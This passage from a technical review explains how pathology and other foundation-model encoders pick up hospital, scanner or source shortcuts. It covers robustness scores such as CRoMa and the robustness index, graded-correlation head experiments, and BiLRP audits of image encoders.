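The problem was much smaller on the other datasets, where the same method gave larger neighbourhoods. The RI covered 99 to 100 per cent of the tiles on TCGA 4×4 (*k* = 71) and 67 to 100 per cent on Tolkach-ESCA (*k* = 61).

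The study first tried giving closer neighbours more weight while keeping the fixed window. On Camelyon, this changed each encoder's score by at most 0.07 and left the ranking almost the same. Weighting can only affect tiles that have both SO and OS neighbours in the window, and few tiles did.

### CRoMa

The study's alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), has no fixed window. For each tile, it finds the five nearest SO neighbours and the five nearest OS neighbours, however far away they are, and compares their average distances:

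CRoMa = (*d*_OS − *d*_SO) / (*d*_OS + *d*_SO)

Distance here is cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Suppose a malignant tile from hospital A is an average distance of 0.30 from the five nearest malignant tiles from hospital B and 0.20 from the five nearest benign tiles from hospital A. The margin is (0.20 − 0.30) / (0.20 + 0.30) = −0.20, so the hospital dominates. If the two distances were swapped, the margin would be 0.20 and biology would dominate.

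Multiplying all distances by the same number leaves the margin unchanged, so an encoder can't improve its score just by spreading its embeddings out. The margin depends on the size of the biological differences relative to the hospital differences. In the ridge regression example, the same ratio influenced how much a head relied on the hospital.

The Camelyon results for ten of the 20 encoders show how much the measures can differ. The two accuracy columns come from nearest-neighbour probes, and the last column gives the average margin of the worst tenth of tiles.

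| Encoder | Biology accuracy | Hospital accuracy | RI | Tiles the RI covers | Median CRoMa | Tiles at or below 0 | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 31% | 0.20 | 13% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 36% | 0.20 | 23% | −0.20 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 38% | 0.19 | 9% | −0.07 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 20% | 0.11 | 35% | −0.35 |
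| H-optimus-1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 17% | 0.08 | 22% | −0.14 |
| UNI2-h | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 13% | 0.04 | 37% | −0.21 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 14% | 0.01 | 47% | −0.19 |
| UNI | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 10% | −0.03 | 65% | −0.22 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 17% | −0.21 | 93% | −0.50 |
| Hibou-L | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 12% | −0.44 | 99% | −0.66 |

Biology accuracy was at least 0.93 for all 20 encoders. Thirteen had a median CRoMa above zero, and seven had a median below zero. Hibou-L's median of −0.44 means that, for a typical tile, the SO neighbours are about 2.6 times as far away as the OS neighbours.

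For a typical tile in Virchow2's representation space, the closest tile with the same diagnosis from the other hospital is the 111th nearest neighbour. For Hibou-L, it is the 9,089th. Only about 10,200 tiles come from the same hospital as the starting tile, so in Hibou-L most of them are typically closer to it than the first match from the other hospital.

Even the better encoders do poorly on some tiles, which averages don't show. Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median margin, but CONCH had nearly twice as many tiles with margins at or below zero. The average margin of the worst tenth of tiles was negative for all 20 encoders on Camelyon, TCGA 4×4 and Tolkach-ESCA. Some of those tiles may be hard to classify for biological reasons. For example, a tile at the edge of a tumour can contain mostly normal tissue, which would place it close to normal tiles even if both hospitals' slides looked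 identical. The study suggests checking whether the worst tiles come from particular diseases or patient groups, but has not yet done so for any encoder.

### How far the measures agree

CRoMa and the RI ranked the encoders in much the same order. The rank correlation between them was 0.95 on Camelyon and TCGA 4×4 and 0.93 on Tolkach-ESCA, even though the RI ignored most of the Camelyon tiles. CRoMa's rankings were also similar across datasets, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. The main exception was Midnight-12k, which ranked seventh on Camelyon but first on the other two, possibly in part because its pretraining data came entirely from TCGA.

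The RI and the median CRoMa agree on the ranking of encoders, but they can disagree about which signal dominates in an encoder near the boundary, and so about whether it counts as robust. On Camelyon, four encoders (Midnight-12k, MUSK, mSTAR and Prov-GigaPath) had an RI below 0.5 but a median CRoMa above zero. The RI uses only tiles with an informative neighbour very close by, and in these encoders the hospital influenced those tiles more than the typical tile.

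Nearest-neighbour probes for the hospital ranked encoders in almost the same order as the more elaborate scores. On Camelyon, the probes' accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.94 with median CRoMa, so encoders that made the hospital easier to identify tended to be less robust. The accuracy of the biology probes had a much weaker correlation, at 0.56. A nearest-neighbour probe might be enough for a quick comparison of encoders, but CRoMa is more useful when a developer wants to know which images are at risk.

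Linear probes can detect hospital information that has little effect on which embeddings are nearest neighbours. Nearest-neighbour probes identified the hospital with 48 to 79 per cent accuracy on TCGA 4×4 and 54 to 94 per cent on Tolkach-ESCA, while PathoROB's linear probes averaged at least 88 per cent over Camelyon and these two datasets for every encoder tested. As in the ridge regression example, this difference arises because the scale of the hospital feature affects nearest-neighbour probes but not linear ones.

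### Whole-slide encoders

The encoders above embed single tiles. A whole-slide encoder combines the embeddings of a slide's tiles into one. This could in principle average out some local differences, but a stain or scanner affects every tile in the same direction.

*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* tested four whole-slide encoders on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, half benign and half cancerous at each centre. Nearest-neighbour probes identified the centre with at least 98.7 per cent accuracy for all four encoders. Only PRISM had a positive median CRoMa, at 0.26. MOOZY scored −0.02, TITAN −0.30 and Prov-GigaPath's slide encoder −0.41. MOOZY identified cancer slightly more accurately than PRISM, so again one could not tell from accuracy which encoder was more robust.

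The study then used 3,000 biopsies and replaced the two labels with six (benign tissue and five grades of cancer). With six labels and two centres, each slide would have five times as many possible OS neighbours as SO neighbours, so the study calculated the margin separately for each pair of labels. All four encoders now had negative median margins, from −0.47 to −0.09. One reason may be that neighbouring grades look more alike than cancer and benign tissue do, while the difference between the centres stays the same. But the two sets of biopsies also differed in composition, so the finer labels may not account for the whole drop.

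### Traces of individual slides

Slides from a single hospital also differ, since each is cut, stained and scanned separately. Ebbert and Della Corte studied nine prostate slides from nine patients, all from one Dutch hospital. The task was to classify tiles as benign or by Gleason pattern, which describes how far the glands have lost their normal structure. The difference between patterns 3 and 4 affects whether a patient needs treatment.

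Ebbert and Della Corte used embeddings from seven encoders to identify which slide a tile came from, with 81 to 90 per cent accuracy. Guessing would be right 11 per cent of the time. On average, 55 to 64 per cent of a tile's 50 nearest neighbours came from its own slide. The slide remained easy to identify after they removed all colour from the tiles, so texture or other structure must carry much of this information.

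Ebbert and Della Corte then compared two tests of Gleason classification. In the first, they trained the classifier on some tiles of a slide and tested it on other tiles of the same slide. In the second, they trained it on eight slides and tested it on the ninth. Accuracy was 72 to 80 per cent in the same-slide test but 47 to 60 per cent on a new slide. They interpret the gap as a sign that slide-specific features confound the classifier.

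Part of the gap may arise because the mix of classes varies between slides. Based on the benchmark's tile counts, always guessing each slide's most common class would be right about 55 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 46 per cent for always guessing pattern 4, the most common class overall. The same-slide test is therefore about nine points easier even for a classifier that has learned nothing about tissue. On new slides, several encoders are barely more accurate than always guessing pattern 4. Each slide also came from a different patient, so a "slide signal" includes real differences between tumours.

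HistoEncoder, trained on prostate tissue, made the slide easiest to identify (90 per cent) but also had the highest accuracy on new slides (60 per cent). Virchow2 made the slide harder to identify (81 per cent) but reached only 47 per cent on new slides. A strong trace of the slide therefore doesn't rule out good performance on new data if the encoder also captures the relevant biology well. HistoEncoder was the only encoder given larger tiles, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, and nine slides are too few to show whether the pattern is general.

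### What a hospital label combines

An embedding that identifies the hospital may reflect the stain or some other difference between hospitals. To find out how much of the signal comes from the stain, Lin and colleagues recoloured the images to match a reference, a step called stain normalisation, and tried again to identify the source institution. The table gives the percentage accuracy before and after recolouring.

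| Encoder | Breast tissue, 13 institutions | Colon tissue, 9 institutions |
|---|---|---|
| UNI | 67.5 → 50.0 | 66.0 → 56.1 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 73.7 → 57.9 | 64.4 → 54.4 |
| Virchow | 56.3 → 47.1 | 53.7 → 54.9 |

Accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons but stayed far above chance in all of them. Lin and colleagues conclude that staining explains only part of the signal. The rest could come from scanners, image compression, tissue preparation or differences between patients. It could also include staining differences that the recolouring failed to remove.

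Scanner differences seem to strongly affect the embeddings of at least one encoder, Phikon-v2. Filiot and colleagues plotted its embeddings of lymph-node tiles from five Dutch hospitals. Tiles from the three hospitals that used the same scanner model merged into one cloud, while the other two hospitals, which each used a different scanner, formed separate clusters. When the researchers grouped the embeddings automatically, the groups matched the hospitals moderately well (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but matched the diagnosis no better than chance. The stains at the last two hospitals may also have been different, so the scanner isn't the only possible explanation for their separate clusters. Henriksen and colleagues could isolate the scanner's effect better in their bowel-cancer study, because one site scanned the same section on five machines.

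Hospital traces also seem to share features that carry over to new hospitals. Lin and colleagues trained a network to recognise the institutions behind TCGA slides, then used it to extract features from oesophageal slides from three sources outside TCGA. A classifier using these features could tell the sources apart with 95 per cent accuracy. But three sources are a small test, and their slides may look very different from one another.

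In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluations rarely link a change in performance to a specific, measurable property of the stain. Their protocol simulates staining changes towards measured targets, so researchers can see which change affects a model. This would help a laboratory more than a hospital score would, because the laboratory can adjust its stain.

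### Readable and used signals

Neighbour scores compare two signals, so an encoder can improve its score without losing any hospital information. In the worked example for CRoMa, the malignant tiles from hospital B were at a distance of 0.30 and the benign tiles from hospital A at 0.20, giving a margin of −0.20. If a new encoder separates benign from malignant tissue more clearly, so that the distance to the benign tiles rises to 0.45, the margin becomes 0.20, although the two hospitals' malignant tiles are as far apart as before. This improves retrieval, and often helps a head trained with a penalty on large weights, but a head trained without one could still pick up the hospital signal.

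High probe accuracy also does not mean that a head will use the hospital signal. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* looked for signs of such use by comparing two classifiers of cancer type. Tiles that a nearest-neighbour classifier often got wrong because of neighbours from the same hospital were also harder for logistic regression to classify. The study takes this as a sign that the hospital affects logistic regression too. But some of these tiles may contain too little tissue to identify the cancer, which would make them hard for any classifier.

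## Experiments that vary the correlation in the downstream training data

To find out whether heads trained for diagnosis use the hospital signal, researchers freeze the encoder and train a series of heads on it, each with a stronger correlation between hospital and diagnosis in its training data. They test every head on images in which the two are uncorrelated. The encoder and the number of training images stay the same, so a fall in accuracy as the training correlation increases is evidence that the heads rely on the hospital signal.

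### Grading the correlation

Researchers set the strength of the association with Cramér's V, which they calculate from a table of diagnoses by hospitals:

*V* = √( χ² / (*M* × min(rows − 1, columns − 1)) ), where χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

*M* is the number of training slides, *O* is the number of those slides in one cell of the table, and *E* is the number expected in that cell if diagnosis and hospital were unrelated.

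Suppose a training set has 400 slides, half of them malignant and half from each of two hospitals. *E* is then 100 for every cell. If hospital A supplies 150 malignant and 50 benign slides and hospital B the reverse, every cell is 50 away from its expected count and adds 50²/100 = 25 to χ². The total is 100, so *V* = √(100/400) = 0.5. Other values of V need these counts:

| V | Malignant A | Benign A | Malignant B | Benign B | Training slides that fit "A means malignant" |
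|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 125 | 75 | 75 | 125 | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 175 | 25 | 25 | 175 | 87.5% |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 100% |

Every row has 200 malignant slides and 200 slides from each hospital, so the heads can't differ merely because one was trained on more malignant slides.

The measured drop in performance depends on the test set. Kömen and colleagues used a test set that reversed the training correlation between hospital and label, so a head that predicts from the hospital alone scores zero. The same head scores 50 per cent on a balanced test set, so drops measured on the two kinds of test set aren't comparable.

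At V = 1, errors may have causes other than the shortcut. The training data contain no tumours with hospital B's stain, so the head might misclassify some of B's tumours even if it gave the hospital no weight. Results for V between 0 and 1 are easier to interpret because the training data still contain all four combinations.

### PathoROB's heads

PathoROB, the benchmark described earlier, includes a graded test on tiles in which logistic regression heads predict tissue type from frozen embeddings. BIFOLD describes one error in which a model had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue and confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile from that hospital as normal.

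As in the earlier scanner artefact example, a strong enough hospital trace can outweigh the evidence from the tissue. A confident miss is especially serious in a clinic because a laboratory that rechecks only uncertain results would not catch it. According to Ebbert and Della Corte, the PathoROB preprint still found drops in performance across hospitals after the team corrected both the images and the embeddings.

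Retrieval and clustering use no head, so their results depend directly on the encoder. In BIFOLD's two-dimensional maps of Camelyon embeddings, Phikon-v2's tiles separate first by hospital, while Virchow2's separate first into tumour and normal tissue and then by hospital. Splitting Phikon-v2's embeddings into two clusters would probably separate the two hospitals. Judging by its neighbour counts, a search for similar cases would probably also favour cases from the same hospital as the query.

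PathoROB summarises each series of heads by the average performance drop, which is the average of *a*(*V*)/*a*(0) − 1 over all levels of *V* above zero. Here *a*(*V*) is the balanced accuracy of the head trained at a given *V*, and balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies.

*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* points out a flaw in this measure. In a task with two classes, a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 and a fall from 0.95 to 0.792 are both losses of about 17 per cent. But guessing already gives 0.50, so the first head has lost everything it had learned, and the second has lost about a third. The study therefore divides each change by the accuracy above chance at V = 0:

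*g*(*V*) = (*a*(*V*) − *a*(0)) / (*a*(0) − chance)

The area under this curve from V = 0 to V = 1 is the normalised integrated performance degradation. A value of −20 per cent means that, averaged over the whole range, the heads lost a fifth of their original advantage over guessing.

The study applied this measure to four whole-slide encoders. It trained heads to detect cancer in prostate biopsies from two centres, using 400 slides for training and validation at each of 11 levels of V. It then tested the heads on balanced slides from those centres and on 324 biopsies from a source that had contributed no training data.

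| Slide encoder | Median CRoMa | Change at known centres | Change at the new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.26 | −7.8% | −8.3% |
| MOOZY | −0.02 | −6.5% | +4.8% |
| TITAN | −0.30 | −18.9% | −12.6% |
| Prov-GigaPath | −0.41 | −24.5% | −10.7% |

The two encoders with the lowest CRoMa, the distance-based robustness score, lost the most at the known centres. MOOZY had a lower CRoMa than PRISM but lost slightly less. MOOZY's pretraining data included biopsies from the same public collection as the two training centres.

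The results at the new source are harder to interpret. With Prov-GigaPath, balanced accuracy there was only 0.548 even at V = 0, so it had very little room to fall. The loss was 1.2 per cent by PathoROB's original measure and 10.7 per cent by the normalised one. Neither figure is very informative, because a change of half a percentage point is a tenth of such a small advantage over chance.

### Predicting the loss from the embedding

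Running a graded test takes labelled data and hundreds of trained heads, whereas CRoMa needs only embeddings and labels for a balanced set of images. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* examined whether CRoMa predicts the result of the graded test. It repeated PathoROB's series for 20 tile encoders on three datasets, with 20 random resamplings, and compared the encoders' rankings by robustness and by normalised loss. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the more robust encoder always had the lower normalised loss.

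| Score and test centres | Camelyon | TCGA 4×4 | Tolkach-ESCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRoMa, known centres | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| RI, known centres | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| CRoMa, unseen centres | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| RI, unseen centres | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

At known centres, embedding geometry is a good predictor of how much damage a shortcut does. This is good evidence that the distances between embeddings affect what heads learn, and it agrees with the ridge regression example, where the regression put more weight on a larger hospital trace. CRoMa has a small advantage over the robustness index (RI) at known centres and none at unseen ones.

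Both scores predict losses less well at unseen hospitals because those losses also depend on where the new hospital lies in the representation space. In the ridge example with the large hospital trace, hospital A had the value +1 and hospital B had −1, and a head trained at a correlation of 0.8 was wrong on 41 per cent of balanced slides from those hospitals. Suppose a third hospital, C, has a stain halfway between theirs, with a value of 0. The hospital term then adds nothing to the head's output, and the head is wrong on only 16 per cent of C's slides, the same rate as without a shortcut. If C's stain matches A's, the error rate is 41 per cent again.

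The encoder and the head are the same in both cases, so no score based on hospitals A and B alone could predict the difference. Scanner effects unrelated to the planted shortcut can also change accuracy at hospital C.

The correlations are also imprecise. With 20 encoders, a rank correlation of 0.64 has an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.3 to 0.8. The effective number of encoders is lower than 20 because some are related. For example, H0-mini was trained to imitate H-optimus-0. Still, CRoMa's correlation was lower at unseen centres on all three datasets, so the direction of the difference is probably real.

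How the study tuned its heads may have affected the size of the losses. It chose each head's penalty from 15 values between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁴ by accuracy on validation data. In the prostate experiment, the validation data was a tenth of each correlated pool, so a penalty that made the head rely more on the hospital could score higher. Many developers would tune a head the same way, so the result is realistic, but a developer with balanced validation data might see smaller losses.

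### From tiles to whole slides

Pathologists diagnose patients from slides, not single tiles, and often only the slide has a label. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, therefore ran the graded test on whole slides. They used six frozen tile encoders and four tasks, each with two classes and two centres:

- AI4SKIN, benign against malignant skin tumours (626 slides).
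- CAMELYON16, lymph nodes with and without cancer (399 slides).
- TCGA-BRCA, two types of breast cancer (204 slides).
- TCGA-NSCLC, two types of lung cancer (266 slides).

The head must combine a slide's many tile embeddings before it can predict a label. Carretero and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. ABMIL learns a weight for each tile and takes a weighted average, so a few heavily weighted tiles can determine the result. TransMIL first uses a transformer to relate the tiles to one another. Both methods train only on the slide's label, so if the hospital predicts that label, the pooling step can learn to favour tiles from which the hospital is easy to identify.

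They trained heads at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with five-fold cross-validation and ten random training samples for each setting, and always tested at V = 0. Balanced accuracy fell as V rose for most combinations of encoder and dataset. To summarise each series, they took the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V, which they call the AUCC. With five evenly spaced levels, it is:

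AUCC = 0.25 × ( *a*(0)/2 + *a*(0.25) + *a*(0.5) + *a*(0.75) + *a*(1)/2 )

The table gives the scores as percentages, without ComBat, a statistical correction that the study also tested. All columns except the last use ABMIL.

| Encoder | AI4SKIN | CAMELYON16 | TCGA-BRCA | TCGA-NSCLC | Average | Average with TransMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.42 | 79.06 | 88.77 | 83.76 | 85.00 | 81.40 |
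| KEEP | 81.99 | 54.76 | 85.69 | 83.35 | 76.45 | 78.83 |
| Virchow2 | 88.63 | 65.49 | 66.58 | 68.01 | 72.18 | 70.50 |
| UNI2 | 87.55 | 63.58 | 67.23 | 69.05 | 71.85 | 70.31 |
| H-optimus-1 | 81.89 | 56.16 | 65.21 | 67.41 | 67.67 | 67.00 |
| Kaiko | 82.80 | 61.57 | 61.69 | 63.02 | 67.27 | 65.29 |

CONCH and KEEP, the two encoders trained on images with text, did far better than the others on the breast and lung tasks. Carretero and colleagues also averaged each slide's tile embeddings and measured how strongly the averages grouped by centre. By this measure, CONCH and KEEP had the most robust slide embeddings and Kaiko had the least robust. Kaiko also had the lowest average AUCC. These results support a link between the hospital signal in the embedding and errors in slide diagnosis, but this link is hard to isolate using the AUCC.

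Suppose one encoder's heads reach balanced accuracies of 90, 88, 84, 75 and 55 per cent at the five levels, and another's reach 80 per cent at every level. Their AUCCs are nearly identical, at 79.9 and 80.0, even though the first encoder is better at the task but vulnerable to the shortcut, while the second is weaker but completely robust. The normalised measure shows the difference, at −25 per cent for the first and zero for the second.

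KEEP's result on CAMELYON16 illustrates this problem. Its AUCC of 54.76 is close to the 50 expected from guessing, even though its embeddings were among the most robust. The heads may have learned to detect cancer at V = 0 and then failed as soon as the correlation appeared, or they may never have been good at the task. The robust embeddings make the second explanation more plausible. A small tumour may occupy only a few tiles in a lymph node, so a head can miss it without relying on a shortcut. H-optimus-1 also scored below 57 on this dataset with both pooling methods, but CONCH's 79.06 shows that heads on some encoders could learn the task.

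The pooling method mattered less than the encoder. ABMIL had a higher average than TransMIL for five of the six encoders, and its average across all six was 1.18 points higher. Almost half of that difference comes from CONCH on CAMELYON16, where ABMIL scored 12.87 points more. KEEP did better with TransMIL on three of the four datasets. The case for choosing ABMIL as a defence against shortcuts is therefore not strong here.

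### Imposed and natural correlations

Researchers set the correlations in these tests by choosing which slides to include. In the four datasets used by Carretero and colleagues, V is only between 0.03 and 0.07 when all slides are counted. The two centres in each dataset may not be typical of medical data, but these values provide a baseline for judging how much the experiment changed the correlation.

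Imposing a strong correlation also reduces the usable training data. TCGA-BRCA has 18 slides of the rarer cancer type, invasive lobular carcinoma, from one centre and 21 from the other. At V = 1, all the lobular training slides must come from a single centre, which leaves at most about 17 after a fifth are held out for testing. Because the number of training slides is the same at every level of V, this shortage limits every training set in the series. Heads trained on so few slides may be unusually likely to learn a shortcut, so a developer with thousands of slides could see smaller drops in performance at the same V.

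A complete correlation is rare but possible, for instance when a team collects every cancer slide from a referral centre and every healthy control from another hospital. Most datasets have at least a few slides that break the pattern. The heads trained at V = 0.75 and V = 1 together determine three-eighths of the AUCC, so conditions that few developers face can heavily affect the ranking of encoders. A developer who knows the correlation in their own data would learn more from the accuracy at that level than from the AUCC.

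With two classes and two centres, the shortcut is also unusually simple, because one direction in the embedding can both separate the centres and predict the label. PathoROB's TCGA 4×4, with four of each, is closer to a real study. But real studies may also have several confounders at once, for example when a hospital changes its scanner halfway through, and a single value of V cannot describe them.

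### Clinical notes from two sources

The same problem arises in text, because clinicians at different institutions write differently. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that detect signs of drug abuse in the social history section of clinical notes. The notes came from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington and from intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, a public hospital database. Signs of drug abuse appeared in 41.1 per cent of the first group and 19.8 per cent of the second, so V was about 0.23 before any manipulation.

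Ding and colleagues kept the correlation in the training data fixed and varied it in the test data. They measured it with α, the share of positive notes at one source divided by the share at the other. They trained at α = 0.33. With equally many notes from each source and 48 per cent positive overall, that means 24 per cent positive at one source and 72 per cent at the other, or a V of 0.48. They tested at many values of α while holding the overall share of positive notes constant.

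For each type of embedding, they fitted a line relating performance to the logarithm of α in the test data. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a classifier finds most positive notes with few false alarms. A slope of zero means the shift has no effect on performance. The table gives the slopes with 48 per cent of notes positive, before and after adjusting for the source.

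| Representation of the text | Slope | Slope after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| List of words present | −0.024 | −0.001 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.044 | −0.012 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | −0.024 | 0.001 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | −0.022 | 0.003 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | −0.027 | −0.003 |

If the logarithm is natural, Sentence-BERT's slope means a loss of about 0.10 when α rises from one-third to three. The slopes give little support to Ding and colleagues' claim that foundation models have some robustness of their own. Llama 2 was about as sensitive as a plain list of words, Sentence-BERT was more sensitive, and the largest Llama 2 was no more robust than the smallest. In a second experiment, on hate speech from two sources, all the slopes were similar. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

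The adjustment gives the head an extra input during training that identifies each note's source. This input has the value 10, so even a small weight gives it a large effect. A penalty on large weights therefore makes the head more likely to capture differences between the sources through the extra input than through habits of wording. For a new note, the method makes a prediction as if the note came from each source in turn, then averages the predictions, weighted by how common each source is. The adjustment flattened the slopes considerably, but it requires a record of every training note's source.

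Researchers now also use graded correlations when they fine-tune language models. In one task, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models to tell correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. The shortcut was an opinion that could be correct, incorrect or unsure. At *p* = 0.95, an incorrect opinion accompanied 95 per cent of the incorrect solutions and 5 per cent of the correct ones. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, V equals 2*p* − 1, here 0.9, even though the confounder has three values. The reference models were trained on balanced data, where V = 0.

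### Spanish code and English prose

When two properties predict the label equally well, the training data cannot determine which one a model should learn. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to distinguish Spanish passages containing code from English prose, then tested it on English passages containing code and on Spanish prose. The model sorted these passages by language, not by whether they contained code.

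For a linear probe, a short calculation predicts the winner. Let *m* be the average embedding of all four kinds of passage. Suppose that Spanish shifts an embedding by *a* and English by −*a*, while code shifts it by *b* and prose by −*b*. The average training passages are then *m* + *a* + *b* and *m* − *a* − *b*. A simple probe scores passages along the direction between them, *a* + *b*. Spanish prose lies at *m* + *a* − *b*, so its score relative to the midpoint is:

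(*a* + *b*)·(*a* − *b*) = |*a*|² − |*b*|²

The probe groups Spanish prose with Spanish code if language shifts the embedding further than code does. This also helps explain why CRoMa predicts the losses of linear heads, since CRoMa compares the hospital's effect on distance with biology's effect.

The researchers repeated the contest with 37 properties of text, such as formality, capital letters and false statements, which gave 663 usable pairs. They could assign each property a single number for its strength, and the stronger property of a pair usually won. When they fitted these numbers without a given pair, they predicted that pair's winner correctly 96.5 per cent of the time for probes and 92.4 per cent for full fine-tuning. For probes, a property's strength closely followed how far it shifted the model's average internal values. This relationship was much weaker for full fine-tuning,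 so a measurement on frozen embeddings may not predict which shortcut a fully fine-tuned model will use.

Naming the intended property in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned model towards using it but had little effect on a probe. Adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker property, corrected the predictions on the other combination in 69 per cent of pairs. This method tended to fail when one property was much stronger than the other. These results need independent confirmation, because an AI system carried out most of the experiments and the researchers thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong.

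## Audits of released models in radiology, vision and cell biology

A graded test requires a known confounder and a dataset that records it, and people who download an encoder often have neither. An audit instead examines the released model to find which input properties shape its embeddings and on which inputs downstream models fail.

### Tracing similarity to parts of an image

Kauffmann and colleagues audited several image encoders in a 2024 preprint, since published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD. Their main tool, BiLRP, estimates which parts of two images make their embeddings similar. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which explains a single number in a network's output by working backwards from it to the pixels. At each layer, LRP divides a unit's value among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions.

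Similarity here means the dot product of two embeddings, so each share of it belongs to a pair of features, one from each image. BiLRP applies LRP to every number in both embeddings and combines the results:

BiLRP(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(*x*)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(*x*′))

Here Φₖ(*x*) is the *k*-th number in the embedding of image *x*, and ⊗ multiplies every share from the first image by every share from the second.

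Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The first X-ray has the embedding (3, 1), and LRP attributes (2, 0) of this to printed text and (1, 1) to the lungs. The second has the embedding (4, 2), with (3, 0) from text and (1, 2) from the lungs. Their similarity is 3×4 + 1×2 = 14, which BiLRP divides as follows:

| | Text in second X-ray | Lungs in second X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Text in first X-ray | 6 | 2 |
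| Lungs in first X-ray | 3 | 3 |

Text paired with text contributes 6 of the 14, twice as much as lungs paired with lungs. Real images have too many pixels for such a table, so Kauffmann and colleagues grouped pixels into patches and drew lines between the pairs of patches that contributed most.

The method requires no diagnoses or records of where images came from. However, a person has to judge whether a highlighted feature is a legitimate cue, and the shares depend on the rules LRP uses to divide values. Changing the feature and measuring the effect is a stronger test.

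### COVID-19 and text on X-rays

PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues used it to recreate a problem from early in the pandemic, when researchers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients and merged them with older collections. They combined 535 images from a public GitHub collection, 342 with COVID-19 and 193 without, with 2,597 images that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collected between 1992 and 2015. Every positive image therefore came from GitHub.

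The training set contained 272 positive and 168 negative images from GitHub and 2,552 negative images from the NIH. These counts give a Cramér's V of 0.76 between source and diagnosis. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings and tested it on 70 positive and 70 negative images from other patients.

The classifier's balanced accuracy was 88.6 per cent. It classified all 45 NIH images in the test set correctly, but on the GitHub images its balanced accuracy was 75.2 per cent and its false-positive rate was 40 per cent. The test set had 25 negative images from GitHub, so the false-positive rate reflects about 10 errors and has an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval of 23 to 59 per cent.

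A rule that labelled every GitHub image as COVID-19 would have reached a balanced accuracy of 82 per cent on the same test set, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well the classifier recognised the disease. The classifier did learn something beyond the source, because that rule would have been wrong on all 25 negative GitHub images.

When Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to pairs of COVID-19 images, it traced their similarity to text-like annotations that appeared in both. The classifier's formula shows how this similarity can affect a diagnosis:

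*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ αᵢ Φ(*x*)·Φ(*x*ᵢ) + θ

A positive score means COVID-19. Each training image *x*ᵢ raises or lowers the score by its weight αᵢ times its similarity to the new image, and θ is a constant. If two images are similar because of their annotations, the annotations contribute to the diagnosis.

LRP heatmaps of the complete classifier also highlighted annotations. In the NIH images, the annotations consistently appeared in the upper right corner and counted as evidence against COVID-19. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that the classifier misclassified many negative GitHub images as COVID-19 because those images lacked the NIH annotations.

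This explanation fits the errors, but the researchers did not erase the annotations and retest the classifier. Other differences between the collections, such as equipment or patients' ages, may have contributed. Merging the two collections created the correlation between annotations and diagnosis, so the correlation is not evidence of bias in PubMedCLIP's pretraining data. The encoder contributed by making the annotations prominent in the embedding.

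### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

Kauffmann and colleagues could test the influence of text more directly on ordinary photographs. They trained linear heads on embeddings from CLIP, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, which resembles SimCLR but prevents collapse differently. For comparison, they used a network trained on ImageNet's labels. All four used the ResNet-50 architecture.

One task was to distinguish eight types of truck and van. Some ImageNet images of garbage trucks have a text logo in the lower left corner, and BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity score for two such images to the logo. Kauffmann and colleagues then pasted a similar logo onto all 400 test images. The other task was to distinguish 16 types of fish, some of which are often pictured in an angler's hands. The researchers tested images with and without people separately, and reweighted the classes in the set with people so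 that a person's presence would no longer predict the type of fish.

The table gives the percentage accuracy.

| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

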